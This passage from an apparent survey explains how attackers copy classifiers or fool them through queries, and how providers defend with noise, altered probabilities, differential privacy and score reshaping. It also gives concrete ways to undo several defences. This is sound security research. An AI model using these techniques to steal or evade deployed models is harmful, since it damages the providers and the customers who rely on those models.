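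The attacker can send the same input many times and average the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of k independent answers has a typical error of σ/√k. An error of 0.05 shrinks to 0.005 after 100 repeats and to 0.0005 after 10,000. By sending each of the three inputs needed to recover this model 100 times, the attacker would estimate the first weight as 2, give or take about 0.07. The attack then takes 300 queries instead of three, while an honest customer who asks once gets the full error of 0.05.

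An attacker who averages many noisy answers learns their average, which isn't always the true probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so a provider would cap noisy answers there. If the true probability is 0.99, the capped answers average about 0.975. But an attacker who knows how the noise works can calculate this shift for every true probability and reverse it. For this reason, *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a study of altered probabilities as a defence, leaves random noise out of its analysis. Against an attacker with unlimited queries, adding noise protects the model no better than always returning the average answer.

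To stop repeated queries from helping, the provider can fix the noise for each input, either by storing the first answer or by computing the noise from the input and a secret key. An attacker who sends the same application 100 times then gets the same answer each time. But the attacker can also ask about incomes of $40,000, $40,001, $40,002 and so on. The true score barely changes, while each application has its own noise, so averaging the answers to 100 neighbouring applications works almost as well as averaging 100 repeats. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this for images, called the smoothing attack, which averages the answers to several slightly distorted copies of each picture. An attacker who fits a model to many different inputs gets much of the same benefit without deliberately averaging answers.

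The provider could make the noise vary smoothly, so that neighbouring inputs get nearly the same noise and averaging over them no longer removes it. The noise then becomes part of the function, so customers are using a slightly different model, which the attacker can copy.

### Randomly flipped labels

A provider who returns only labels can add noise by sometimes giving the wrong one. Suppose the bank flips each answer with probability ρ. In the search for the income threshold, one wrong answer sends the attacker into the wrong half of the range. If ρ is 10%, the attacker can ask each question seven times and take the majority answer. The search then takes 84 queries instead of 12 and succeeds about 97% of the time. If ρ is 40%, the same reliability requires asking each question about 185 times, or roughly 2,200 queries in total.

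Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, turned this into a general result. Take any label-only attack on a two-class model that needs q queries without noise and fails with probability at most r. If the provider flips every label with a probability of at most ρ, and ρ is below one half, an attacker who uses majority votes can succeed with probability at least 1 − 2r using this many queries:

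N = 8 q ln(q/r) / (1 − 2ρ)²

The flip rate affects only the last factor, 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. The factor has this form because right answers outnumber wrong ones by a share of 1 − 2ρ, and random variation in that share shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. The rest of the multiplier, 8 ln(q/r), provides enough repeats to trust all the majority votes at once. It is about 91 for q = 900 and r = 1%, so the guaranteed number of queries is about 140 times the noise-free number at a 10% flip rate and 2,300 times at 40%.

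Better algorithms need far fewer queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked a linear classifier with 64 features and stopped when the direction of the recovered weights was within 0.0001 of the true one. Without noise, they needed 900 queries, which would cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. When each answer had a 40% chance of being flipped, they needed 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65. That is about 41 times as many, but they used a different algorithm for the noisy case, so the increase can't be attributed to noise alone. A bank that gave 40% of its applicants the wrong decision would ruin its service, and the attack would still cost less than four dollars.

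Majority votes fail if the flip rate reaches one half for some inputs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed a defence that raises the flip rate to about that level near the decision boundary. The provider learns a family of linear classifiers that are all accurate on ordinary data, and picks one at random for each query. The classifiers agree on clear cases but disagree on close ones, where an adaptive search soon concentrates. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the flip rate there was around 50%, sometimes slightly more. The best search algorithms could not recover the model.

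A cruder attack could still estimate the direction of the model's weights despite noisy labels near the boundary. The attacker sends random inputs of equal length, adds up those labelled "yes", subtracts those labelled "no", and uses the direction of the total as the estimate. Most random inputs lie far enough from the boundary for their labels to be informative, and the errors on close cases tend to cancel. Getting within 0.1 of the true direction took up to 10,000 queries, and getting within 0.001 took about 10 million, which cost about $1,000. The defence made a precise copy much more expensive, but a rough copy remained cheap.

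### Noise added to the input

Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, proposed changing the input instead of the output. Take a model that computes α + βx. The provider secretly replaces x with

g(x) = (1 + γ)x + γλz

where z is a new random number for each query, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the provider chooses γ and λ. If the true slope β is 2 and γ is 0.1, the answers scatter around a line with slope 2.2. An attacker who fits a line to them gets 2.2, and sending more queries only brings the estimate closer to that wrong value.

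The bias comes entirely from stretching the input by a factor of 1 + γ. The random term adds scatter to the answers, which averaging removes, but that scatter can also help the attacker undo the bias. Its standard deviation around the line is βγλ, so an attacker who knows λ can measure it, divide it by λ and subtract the result from the fitted slope. If λ is 1, the standard deviation is 0.2, and subtracting it from the fitted slope of 2.2 gives the true slope of 2.

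The bias also distorts the answers customers receive. The average squared change in the answers is (βγ)²(Var(x) + λ²), where Var(x) is the variance of the inputs, so doubling γ quadruples it. Grana points out that logistic regression reduces this distortion. Stretching moves extreme inputs the most, but the probability curve is nearly flat there. For example, raising a logit from 4 to 4.4 changes the probability only from 0.982 to 0.988.

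The method hides the original model's parameters but not the service's behaviour. The slope of 2.2 describes the service customers actually get, so an attacker can use it to build a working copy. Grana's method is aimed at attackers who want the parameters themselves, such as a firm trying to learn how much an advertisement changes people's chance of buying a product. The analysis covers linear and logistic regression and does not include a test on real data.

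### Differential privacy

The theory behind adding noise is firmer when the secret is the training data. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim laid its foundation in 2003, in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*. They considered a database with one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether each borrower defaulted. An attacker may name any group and ask how many of them defaulted, and the database returns a count with an error of at most E.

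Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group and then finds any list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. Let m be the number of people who defaulted but whom the list marks as having repaid. For that group, the true count of defaults is m and the list's count is 0. The returned answer was within E of both, so m is at most 2E. The same argument limits the mistakes in the other direction to 2E, so the list contains at most 4E errors. With 1,000 borrowers and answers off by up to 10, the list is correct for at least 960 of them.

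Asking about every group would take 2^1,000 queries. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an efficient attacker can recover almost all the bits from randomly chosen groups, and the number of groups needed grows only slightly faster than n. The theorem shows that a database can't answer an unlimited number of questions accurately and still keep its records private. It doesn't show that a classifier's customers can reconstruct its training data, because they can't usually ask for counts over groups of records.

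Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what answers can reveal about any one record. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy loss, and δ, which may be zero, is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, replacing one borrower's record with another makes no output more than about 10.5% more likely. Changing one record changes a count by at most 1, so a database can meet this standard by adding suitable random noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count.

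Privacy losses add up over queries. If each of 100 answers has a loss of 0.1, the total can reach 10, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless because e^10 is about 22,000. In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved that when the losses are small, a better bound on the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. For 10,000 answers with a loss of 0.01 each, simple addition gives 100, while their bound gives about 6.3 with δ at one in a million. To keep the total fixed, the noise on each answer must therefore grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers, which cancels what an attacker gains by averaging.

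A provider can avoid this growth by adding the noise once, during training. The same guarantee then covers anything customers compute from the finished model's answers, however many queries they send.

Differential privacy protects individual records, though, and doesn't hide the function that the model learned from them. If the bank trains its classifier this way and returns exact probabilities, an attacker can still recover all 1,001 parameters with 1,001 queries. But the attacker can't tell with any confidence whether a particular borrower's record was in the training data. The model's weight for debts reflects thousands of borrowers and hardly depends on any one of them, so an attacker can learn it without violating the privacy guarantee.

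### Noise near the decision boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) adapts differential privacy to hide a two-class model's decision boundary. The provider randomises only the answers to inputs within a distance Δ of the boundary. To check whether an input is that close, the provider moves each feature up and down by Δ in turn and sees whether the label changes. For a mushroom data set with 113 features, this can take 226 extra runs of the model per query.

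Inside the zone, the provider returns the true label with probability

½ + √(e^2ε − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.01, the strictest setting in the experiments, the provider returns the true label for an input in the zone near the decision boundary about 53.5% of the time, so the answer is close to a coin toss. The provider also stores each randomised answer and returns it whenever the same input is repeated. Boundary differential privacy guarantees that someone who sees the answers to two inputs in this zone learns almost nothing about whether their true labels match.

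Zheng and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression and small neural networks, using the mushroom data and US census records. On inputs near the boundary, copies agreed with the original up to 12% less often than without the defence. This was 5% to 7% better than flipping labels everywhere at a rate that gave the same overall agreement. At the strictest setting, more than 80% of answers stayed correct in three of the four tests, and fewer did in the fourth. The wrong answers went to customers with borderline cases, who may most need a reliable decision.

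The paper states that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send. This doesn't follow from the definition, which compares only two answers at a time, because small losses add up over many queries. Storing answers prevents an attacker from getting fresh noise by repeating a query, but neighbouring inputs still get independent noise. About 53.5% of neighbours get "yes" on one side of the boundary and about 46.5% on the other. An attacker can detect that difference with about 200 times as many queries as they would need without noise, according to the formula 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

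An attacker can use fewer queries by looking for the edges of the randomised zone. Suppose that an applicant's true threshold is $24,000 and that the bank randomises its answers between $22,000 and $26,000. The attacker sends 20 applications with incomes a few cents apart. Inside the zone, the chance that all 20 come back "yes" is about four in a million, so 20 identical answers mean that the attacker is outside it. Two halving searches of twelve steps each, with 20 queries per step, find both edges to within $10. This takes 480 queries in total, and the midpoint between the edges is the threshold. If the boundary is curved, the midpoint still shows roughly where it lies. Attackers used the same kind of substitute boundary against watermark detectors.

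### Misleading a surrogate in training

Random errors push a surrogate's training in random directions, so their effects cancel out over many queries. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the difference between its probabilities and the ones it receives, so a provider can instead choose false probabilities that lead to bad adjustments. Most of these defences try to keep the most likely class on top, so that customers who need only the label still get the same one.

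Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, introduced an early version called reverse sigmoid. Let s be the sigmoid function, which logistic regression uses to turn a logit into a probability. The provider replaces each probability y with

y − β(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The settings β and γ control the size and shape of the change. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.2, true probabilities of 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001 become 0.681, 0.145 and 0.174. The first class stays on top, but the third, which the model had almost ruled out, now appears likelier than the second. Because two different true probabilities can produce the same altered value, the attacker can't reverse the formula one number at a time.

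On CIFAR-10 images, surrogates trained on 19,200 answers agreed with the original model 82% of the time without the defence and 40% with it. The accuracy of the provider's answers fell from 75% to 73%. The defence harmed customers who needed the probabilities much more. On MNIST digits, the altered probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.17 per class, and the largest possible average with ten classes is 0.2.

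Lee and colleagues also gave the attacker the defence's exact settings. The attacker tried building the same formula into the surrogate, changing the training objective and training a small network to restore the true probabilities, but all three failed, with agreement of 22% or less. Training on the top label alone raised agreement to 78%. Without the defence, an attacker using probabilities reached the same level with 4,800 queries, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries the label-only attacker needed.

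The same trick works against every defence that keeps the top label correct, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can keep only the label with the largest probability, which is exactly what a label-only provider would have returned. Such a defence therefore cannot protect a model better than label-only answers do. It may still be worth having if it protects almost as well and gives customers more useful answers.

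### Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection

Later methods interfere more directly with the surrogate's training. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz developed prediction poisoning, which *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes as a weighted average of the true probabilities and a harmful set. The provider picks the harmful set to maximize the angle between the resulting update to the surrogate's weights and the update the true probabilities would cause. Increasing the harmful set's share of the average disrupts the surrogate more but makes the answers less accurate for customers.

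In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) introduced gradient redirection, a faster way to choose the false probabilities. The provider picks a direction in which to push the surrogate's weights and calculates how far one unit of probability on each class would push them that way. It then moves probability from the classes that push least to the one that pushes most, until the answer has changed by the permitted amount.

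Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three classes push the surrogate by −1, 0.5 and 2 per unit of probability. The true answer then pushes it by −0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.4. If the provider may move 0.1 of probability, the best choice is to move it from the first class to the third. This changes the answer to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the push to −0.1. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds the largest possible push. They use the same direction for every query so that the pushes add up instead of cancelling.

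The provider can't see the attacker's surrogate, so it has to calculate the pushes on a stand-in. In the experiments, the researchers trained the stand-in on the attacker's own queries, which they assumed arrived in one batch. A real provider would have to answer the first queries before seeing the rest.

With no defence, surrogates trained on images similar to CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 9%. When the provider gave up one percentage point of its own accuracy, random noise raised the surrogates' error to 9.8%, prediction poisoning to 12.6% and gradient redirection to 16.4%. The effect depends on how much the provider distorts the answers. When Mazeika and colleagues limited the total change in the probabilities to 0.1 on average, gradient redirection raised the error only to 9.5%, compared with 15.5% at a limit of 0.5. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that a provider who poisons every answer has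 to keep the poison weak enough for the answers to stay useful to honest users.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested attackers who trained surrogate models on only the top label of each altered answer. These surrogates lost less accuracy as the distortion grew, but in most settings they did worse than surrogates trained on the altered probabilities. The researchers count this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that in those settings a provider would have been better protected by returning only labels.

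### Attackers who reverse the changes

Tang and colleagues compared these defences against attackers who know how the provider alters the answers. Most of the defences could change each answer's probabilities by a total of 1.0, half the largest possible change, but could not change the top label. The attacker sent 50,000 ordinary photographs to each model and trained a surrogate of the same design on the answers. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, on which the original model scored 85.67%.

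| What the provider returns | Surrogate trained on the answers as given | Surrogate trained after D-DAE restores the answers | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 83.00% | 83.00% | 83.00% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 80.76% | 82.81% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.20% | 80.16% | 82.80% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.22% | 77.38% | 82.78% |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal | 79.53% | 75.20% | 81.76% |
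| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 50.97% | 80.83% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 74.28% | 75.17% |
| Label only | 72.47% | 73.23% | 75.81% |

The D-DAE attack trains a network to turn altered probabilities back into true ones. The attacker gets the training data by applying the defence to small models of their own. D-DAE recovers most of what the attacker had lost to prediction poisoning, although that defence looks better than label-only answers in the first column.

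For every defence except label-only answers, the last column shows results for an even stronger method, which Tang and colleagues call the partial Bayes attack. The attacker makes a large table of possible true answers and their altered versions, looks up each answer received, and averages the true answers that could have produced it. To keep the table manageable, the researchers filled it with examples close to the true answer, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The last column therefore overstates what such an attacker could do today, but a defence is fragile if it depends on the attacker having a poor table.

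Adaptive misinformation, the defence from the 2019 paper of that name, gives misleading answers only to inputs that look different from the training data. This sometimes changes the top label too, so an attacker who used only labels got 67.20% accuracy instead of 72.47%. The defence also lowered the provider's accuracy to 84.16%. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which tests a label-only copying attack, stronger settings of the same defence lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%.

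Tang and colleagues designed the two ModelGuard defences. ModelGuard-W chooses the change that would most mislead an attacker who treats the answers as true, and it fails badly in the last column. ModelGuard-S gives the same response for many different true answers. For each top label, the provider keeps a list of earlier answers. For a new query, it returns the first answer on the list that is within the permitted distance of the true one. If there is none, it returns the true answer and adds it to the list. The attacker cannot work out which of the many possible true answers led to the response, even with unlimited computing power.

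Returning the first match rather than the closest keeps answers from changing as the list grows. When the researchers tried returning the closest match and sent the same 50,000 images twice, 2,335 answers changed. Averaging the two replies cut the attacker's error on those images from 0.300 to 0.193. Returning the first match still leaks a little, because each new entry on the list is an exact answer. An attacker who was the service's only user would know that any answer they hadn't seen before was exact, which could help them solve for the parameters of a simple model.

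ModelGuard-S protects about as well as label-only answers but no better, as expected from the argument about discarding probabilities. Its advantage is that customers still learn something about the model's confidence, which they need to spot images unlike anything the model was trained on. In the tests, this detection still worked well when the total change to the probabilities was limited to 0.75.

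The effectiveness of either defence depends on the model. For a model that classifies 200 bird species, the strongest attack on true probabilities produced a surrogate with 71.28% accuracy, compared with 55.56% under ModelGuard-S and 53.33% with labels alone. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.86%, 85.36% and 86.16%. When there are few classes, the label alone gives the attacker most of the information needed to train a surrogate.

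### Replacing the model

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole model instead of altering its answers one by one. It trains the replacement to match the original on ordinary images and to be hard to imitate on distorted versions of them, which stand in for an attacker's queries. It trains three networks of different designs this way and returns the average of their probabilities. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 against attackers who generated their own images, sending 20 million queries when they received probabilities and 8 million when they received labels.

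| Defence | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Surrogate trained on labels | Provider's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 94.91% |
| Random noise | 84.28% | 84.02% | 93.98% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.06% | 84.06% | 94.58% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.33% | 84.28% | 94.65% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 95.46% |

In the first four rows, as usual, altered probabilities slow down an attacker who trusts them but make almost no difference to one who uses labels. MISLEADER's most striking result, 40.70%, has the same weakness, because an attacker who receives the probabilities can turn them into labels and use the label-only attack, which reached 71.04% with fewer queries.

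That is still well below the 84.67% for labels from the undefended model, so MISLEADER seems to beat the label-only limit. That limit applies only when the labels are correct on the inputs the attacker sends. The replacement model must label ordinary photographs correctly, but it can give artificial images labels that the original would not have given. An attacker with ordinary photographs would get correct labels, as customers do, but Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER also does better than the other defences against attackers who use real images, often by more than five percentage points.

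MISLEADER slightly improves accuracy for honest users, because the average of three networks is often more accurate than one. However, the provider has to train three networks against simulated attackers and run all three for every query. The surrogates in the table were single networks, and in a separate test attackers did best when their surrogate had the same design as the model they were copying. An adaptive attacker could train the same mix of three networks, but Cheng and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

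## Fooling a classifier and identifying its training data by queries

An attacker usually needs far fewer queries to find one application that the bank's model gets wrong than to copy the model. The attacker can also use the search for such inputs to test whether the bank trained the model on a particular borrower's record.

### Searching with scores

The earlier logistic regression, with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, gives a logit of 2.5 at (1, 0), so it answers "yes". The attacker wants the smallest change to the input that turns the answer to "no". Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. The slopes are therefore 2 and −1, and the logit falls fastest in the direction (−2, 1). The attacker needs three queries to find this direction. Moving by half that vector leads to (0, 0.5), where the logit is zero, and just beyond that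 point the answer is "no". The change has a length of about 1.12, and no shorter one works.

When there are more than two classes, the attacker tracks the margin, which is the score of the current label minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. The slopes of a neural network's scores change with the input, so the attacker has to take many small steps and measure the slopes again after each one.

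Images make the measurement expensive. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and testing each one separately would take that many extra queries per step. ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates the slopes for only a small random selection of these numbers at a time. NES, from 2018, changes the whole image at once. The attacker adds a faint random pattern u, scaled by a small step μ, and compares the margin f before and after:

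slope estimate = u × (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ

Patterns that change the margin a lot therefore count for more. The attacker averages the estimates from several patterns, moves the image in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested NES with 20 patterns per step for small CIFAR-10 images and 100 for larger photographs.

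Later attacks do not estimate the slope. Square Attack, from 2020, changes a random square of the image and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, compared NES and Square Attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacks could change each value by at most 0.05. Both attacks fooled the classifier on every image, NES with an average of 1,032 queries and Square Attack with 77. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, still use Square Attack as their test because a 2025 benchmark ranked it the strongest attack of this kind.

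### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change has helped, because the label stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary. The attacker therefore starts from an input that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original.

In the example, the attacker might start from (−1, 0), which the classifier labels "no". A halving search between this point and the original, (1, 0), finds the boundary at (−0.25, 0), 1.25 from the original. Boundary Attack, from 2018, then takes random steps along the boundary and small steps towards the original, keeping those that preserve the wrong label. It uses little of the information from its earlier queries.

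HopSkipJump, published two years later, uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. The attacker makes many small random changes to the boundary point, queries each result, then adds up the changes that get "no" and subtracts those that get "yes". The total points roughly straight across the boundary, in this case along (−2, 1). Moving that way takes the attacker to, say, (−0.75, 0.25). A halving search from there towards the original meets the boundary at about (−0.17, 0.17), which reduces the distance to the original from 1.25 to 1.18. Further rounds bring the distance close to the minimum of 1.12.

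Sign-OPT, also from 2020, uses a single label to compare two directions. For example, when the boundary is 1.25 away in the current direction, the attacker tilts the direction slightly and queries the point 1.25 away in the new direction. A "no" means the boundary is closer in the new direction, so the tilt helped.

Another family of attacks restricts the search to patterns that move every pixel value by the same amount, either up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all plus signs, flips the signs in one half of the list and then the other, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and so on. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a score-based attack in which getting only the signs of the most influential 20%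 to 30% of values right was enough to fool classifiers on more than 70% of images.

### How many queries the scores save

In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) ran both kinds of search on the same ImageNet classifier. The table shows the share of 250 photographs on which each attack succeeded with a total change of length 5 or less.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
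|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit-TD | Scores | 94.0% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 64.0% | 88.4% | 99.6% |
| GeoDA | Labels | 50.0% | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 36.4% | 62.4% | 88.0% |

Hiding the classifier's scores slowed attackers considerably, but with 20,000 queries HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, matched attacks that use the scores. Label-only attacks also improved quickly. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries, the earlier Boundary Attack succeeded on 36.2% of images and HopSkipJump on 86.4%.

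Chen and colleagues consider label-only attacks too slow to be much of a threat. They tested Square Attack and RamBo, a label-only attack, with 2,500 queries each against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy. With changes of length 1 or less, Square Attack cut the accuracy to 2.22%, while RamBo left it at 94.74%. But in Byun and colleagues' earlier test, HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, succeeded on 86.4% of images with fewer queries and the same limit on the change. The classifiers differed, though hardly enough to explain such a gap, so RamBo was probably a poor choice to represent label-only attacks at 2,500 queries.

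Researchers have kept reducing the number of queries these attacks need. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum to the search in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack estimates the slope slightly ahead of its current position, in the direction it has been moving, and can also use information from surrogates. They report that it needs fewer queries than 13 earlier label-only attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues improve the starting point instead. They choose a promising first pattern by analysing the coarse and fine detail in the original image, which takes no queries. They then flip signs in whole regions so that useful patterns stay intact. They report the largest gains when few queries are allowed, and the attack also worked on commercial services.

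These results matter because many services already hide their scores, and Xu and colleagues give cloud image recognition and biometric checks as examples. Label-only attacks can still need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out, and a provider can watch for that pattern.

### Small random noise in the input

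Both kinds of search compare the answers to nearly identical inputs. A provider can disturb the comparison by adding a little fresh noise to every input before passing it to the model. Suppose the provider of the logistic regression adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each input. The difference between two logits then varies randomly by about 0.06. If an attacker takes a step of 0.001 along the first input, the logit changes by 0.002, which is too small to detect through the noise. A step of 0.1 changes the logit by 0.2, which is still easy to detect.

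Qin and colleagues show that the protection depends on this ratio of the provider's noise to the attacker's step. In their analysis, the number of queries that an NES-style attack may need grows with (ratio + 0.71)². Noise as large as the step multiplies that number by about six, and noise ten times as large multiplies it by about 230. Fu and colleagues object that this is an upper bound, whereas a provider needs to know the minimum number of queries an attacker would need.

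As with rounding, the attacker can take longer steps, but only up to a point. In one of Qin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The noise only slightly reduces accuracy for honest users. Byun and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the inputs of their ImageNet classifier, which lowered its accuracy from 76.13% to 75.47%. At 20,000 queries, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 87.9% to 10.0%, and HopSkipJump's fell from 99.6% to 8.4%. The noise disrupts label-only attacks because they concentrate their queries at the decision boundary, where a tiny disturbance can change the label. On CIFAR-10, this noise changed the label for about a quarter of the attackers' queries but for only 2.1% of ordinary images.

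An adaptive attacker can try to overcome the noise by repeating each query and taking a majority vote. Byun and colleagues tested this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 and concluded that voting does worse for the same number of queries, but their results support this only when the attacker makes relatively few queries. With 10,000 queries, five votes per input lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. With 200,000 queries, 20 votes per input raised it from 31.0% to 46.6%. The noise still protected the classifier considerably, since HopSkipJump succeeded on 89.2% of images with only 10,000 queries without noise.

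The noise gave much less protection against Square Attack. Qin and colleagues let their attackers choose the best step size and average up to ten answers per input. With noise of 0.02 on an ImageNet classifier, Square Attack still succeeded on about 90% of images, and the successful attacks took an average of 82 queries, compared with 77 without noise. When Fu and colleagues tested the same amount of noise with the same limit on pixel changes, the classifier still labelled 53% of images correctly after the attack. They used a different network, but they also did not average answers and stopped the attack at 2,500 queries, while Qin and colleagues' basic budget was 10,000. A provider who relies on the 53% figure is assuming that the attacker will not tune the attack.

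### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues designed a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which alters the scores so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. The provider divides the possible margins into intervals 6 logits wide and reverses the order within each. True margins of 5 and 4 appear as 1 and 2, so an attacker who reduces the margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. A positive margin stays positive, so the label doesn't change.

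The provider can also adjust the logits so that the highest probability matches how often the model is right, which makes the defence attractive for honest users. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.52% to 2.46%, and accuracy stayed at about 94.8%. After 2,500 Square Attack queries, the defended classifier's accuracy was 80.59%, compared with 0.09% for the undefended one.

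An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for changes that raise the displayed margin. Chen and colleagues tested this attack with 100 queries, and accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They also designed a version in which the displayed margin follows a sine curve, and its accuracy against the same attack was 76.41%. They argue that real attackers would first have to discover which defence they face, which takes effort and queries.

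Fu and colleagues gave the attacker 2,500 queries. The attacker tried to lower the displayed margin and, when that stopped working, tried to raise it for a while. They also tested two searches that sometimes accept changes that seem to make things worse. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly.

| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Search that alternates direction | Worst result of the four searches |
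|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.8% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| AAA, reversed margins | 79.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| AAA, sine curve | 61.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

The last row is Fu and colleagues' own defence. It turns a true margin m between 0 and 6 into either 1.8 + 0.7m or 1.8 − 0.3m, and switches between the two formulas many times as m grows. A true margin of 5 may appear as 5.3 or as 0.3. Fu and colleagues say that an attacker can't tell which formula produced a given answer, or therefore whether a lower number means that the true margin has fallen.

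But the attacker can tell which formula was used from the answer itself, because the first never gives less than 1.8 and the second never gives more. If the attacker sees 0.6, the second formula must apply, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6) / 0.3, or 4. An attacker who knows the interval width of 6 and the 0.3 in the formula can recover every true margin this way and then run the ordinary attack as if there were no defence, which would bring accuracy down to about 3%. None of the four searches in the test tried this, so the 66.3% holds only against attackers who don't know these two settings. The reversed margins of the first AAA design are even easier to undo, because reversing them again restores the original order.

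### Why the classifier stays fragile

Reshaping the scores doesn't change any label, so it does nothing against label-only search, as both groups acknowledge. It hides the slope but doesn't move the decision boundary or correct the model's mistakes. Adversarial training is meant to move the boundary by training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack was 67.44% with this method. Accuracy was higher with AAA, but adversarial training doesn't depend on misleading the attacker. It also makes the model much less accurate for honest users. Ordinary accuracy fell from 94.78% to 87.02% in the CIFAR-10 test, and Byun and colleagues report a fall from 76.13% to 57.9% on ImageNet.

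As the attack on MetaMind showed, an attacker with a surrogate doesn't need the target's hidden slopes. Adversarial examples can transfer because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns in the data, so their boundaries often lie in similar places. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, in their survey of attacks on image classifiers, found that attackers who know something about the training data or process can do almost as well with surrogates as attackers who have access to the model. Liu and colleagues report that transfer is less reliable when the surrogate has a very different design or was trained on a different kind of image.

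Attackers can also combine surrogate models with queries. QueryNet trains three surrogates on the target's answers and uses them to choose promising inputs. Against the AAA defense on CIFAR-10, it cut accuracy to 50.01% within 100 queries, while Square Attack left it at 81.36%. Byun and colleagues found that input noise alone could not stop Subspace Attack, which takes its search directions from surrogates. Adding adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

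### Attackers who get no reply

Some classifiers' outputs are never visible to the attacker. A network intrusion detection system, for example, examines an organisation's network traffic and sends alerts to the security staff, so an attacker who controls one computer on the network and wants to stay hidden sees neither scores nor labels. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research on fooling these systems and finds that many papers assume attackers who can query the detector without limit.

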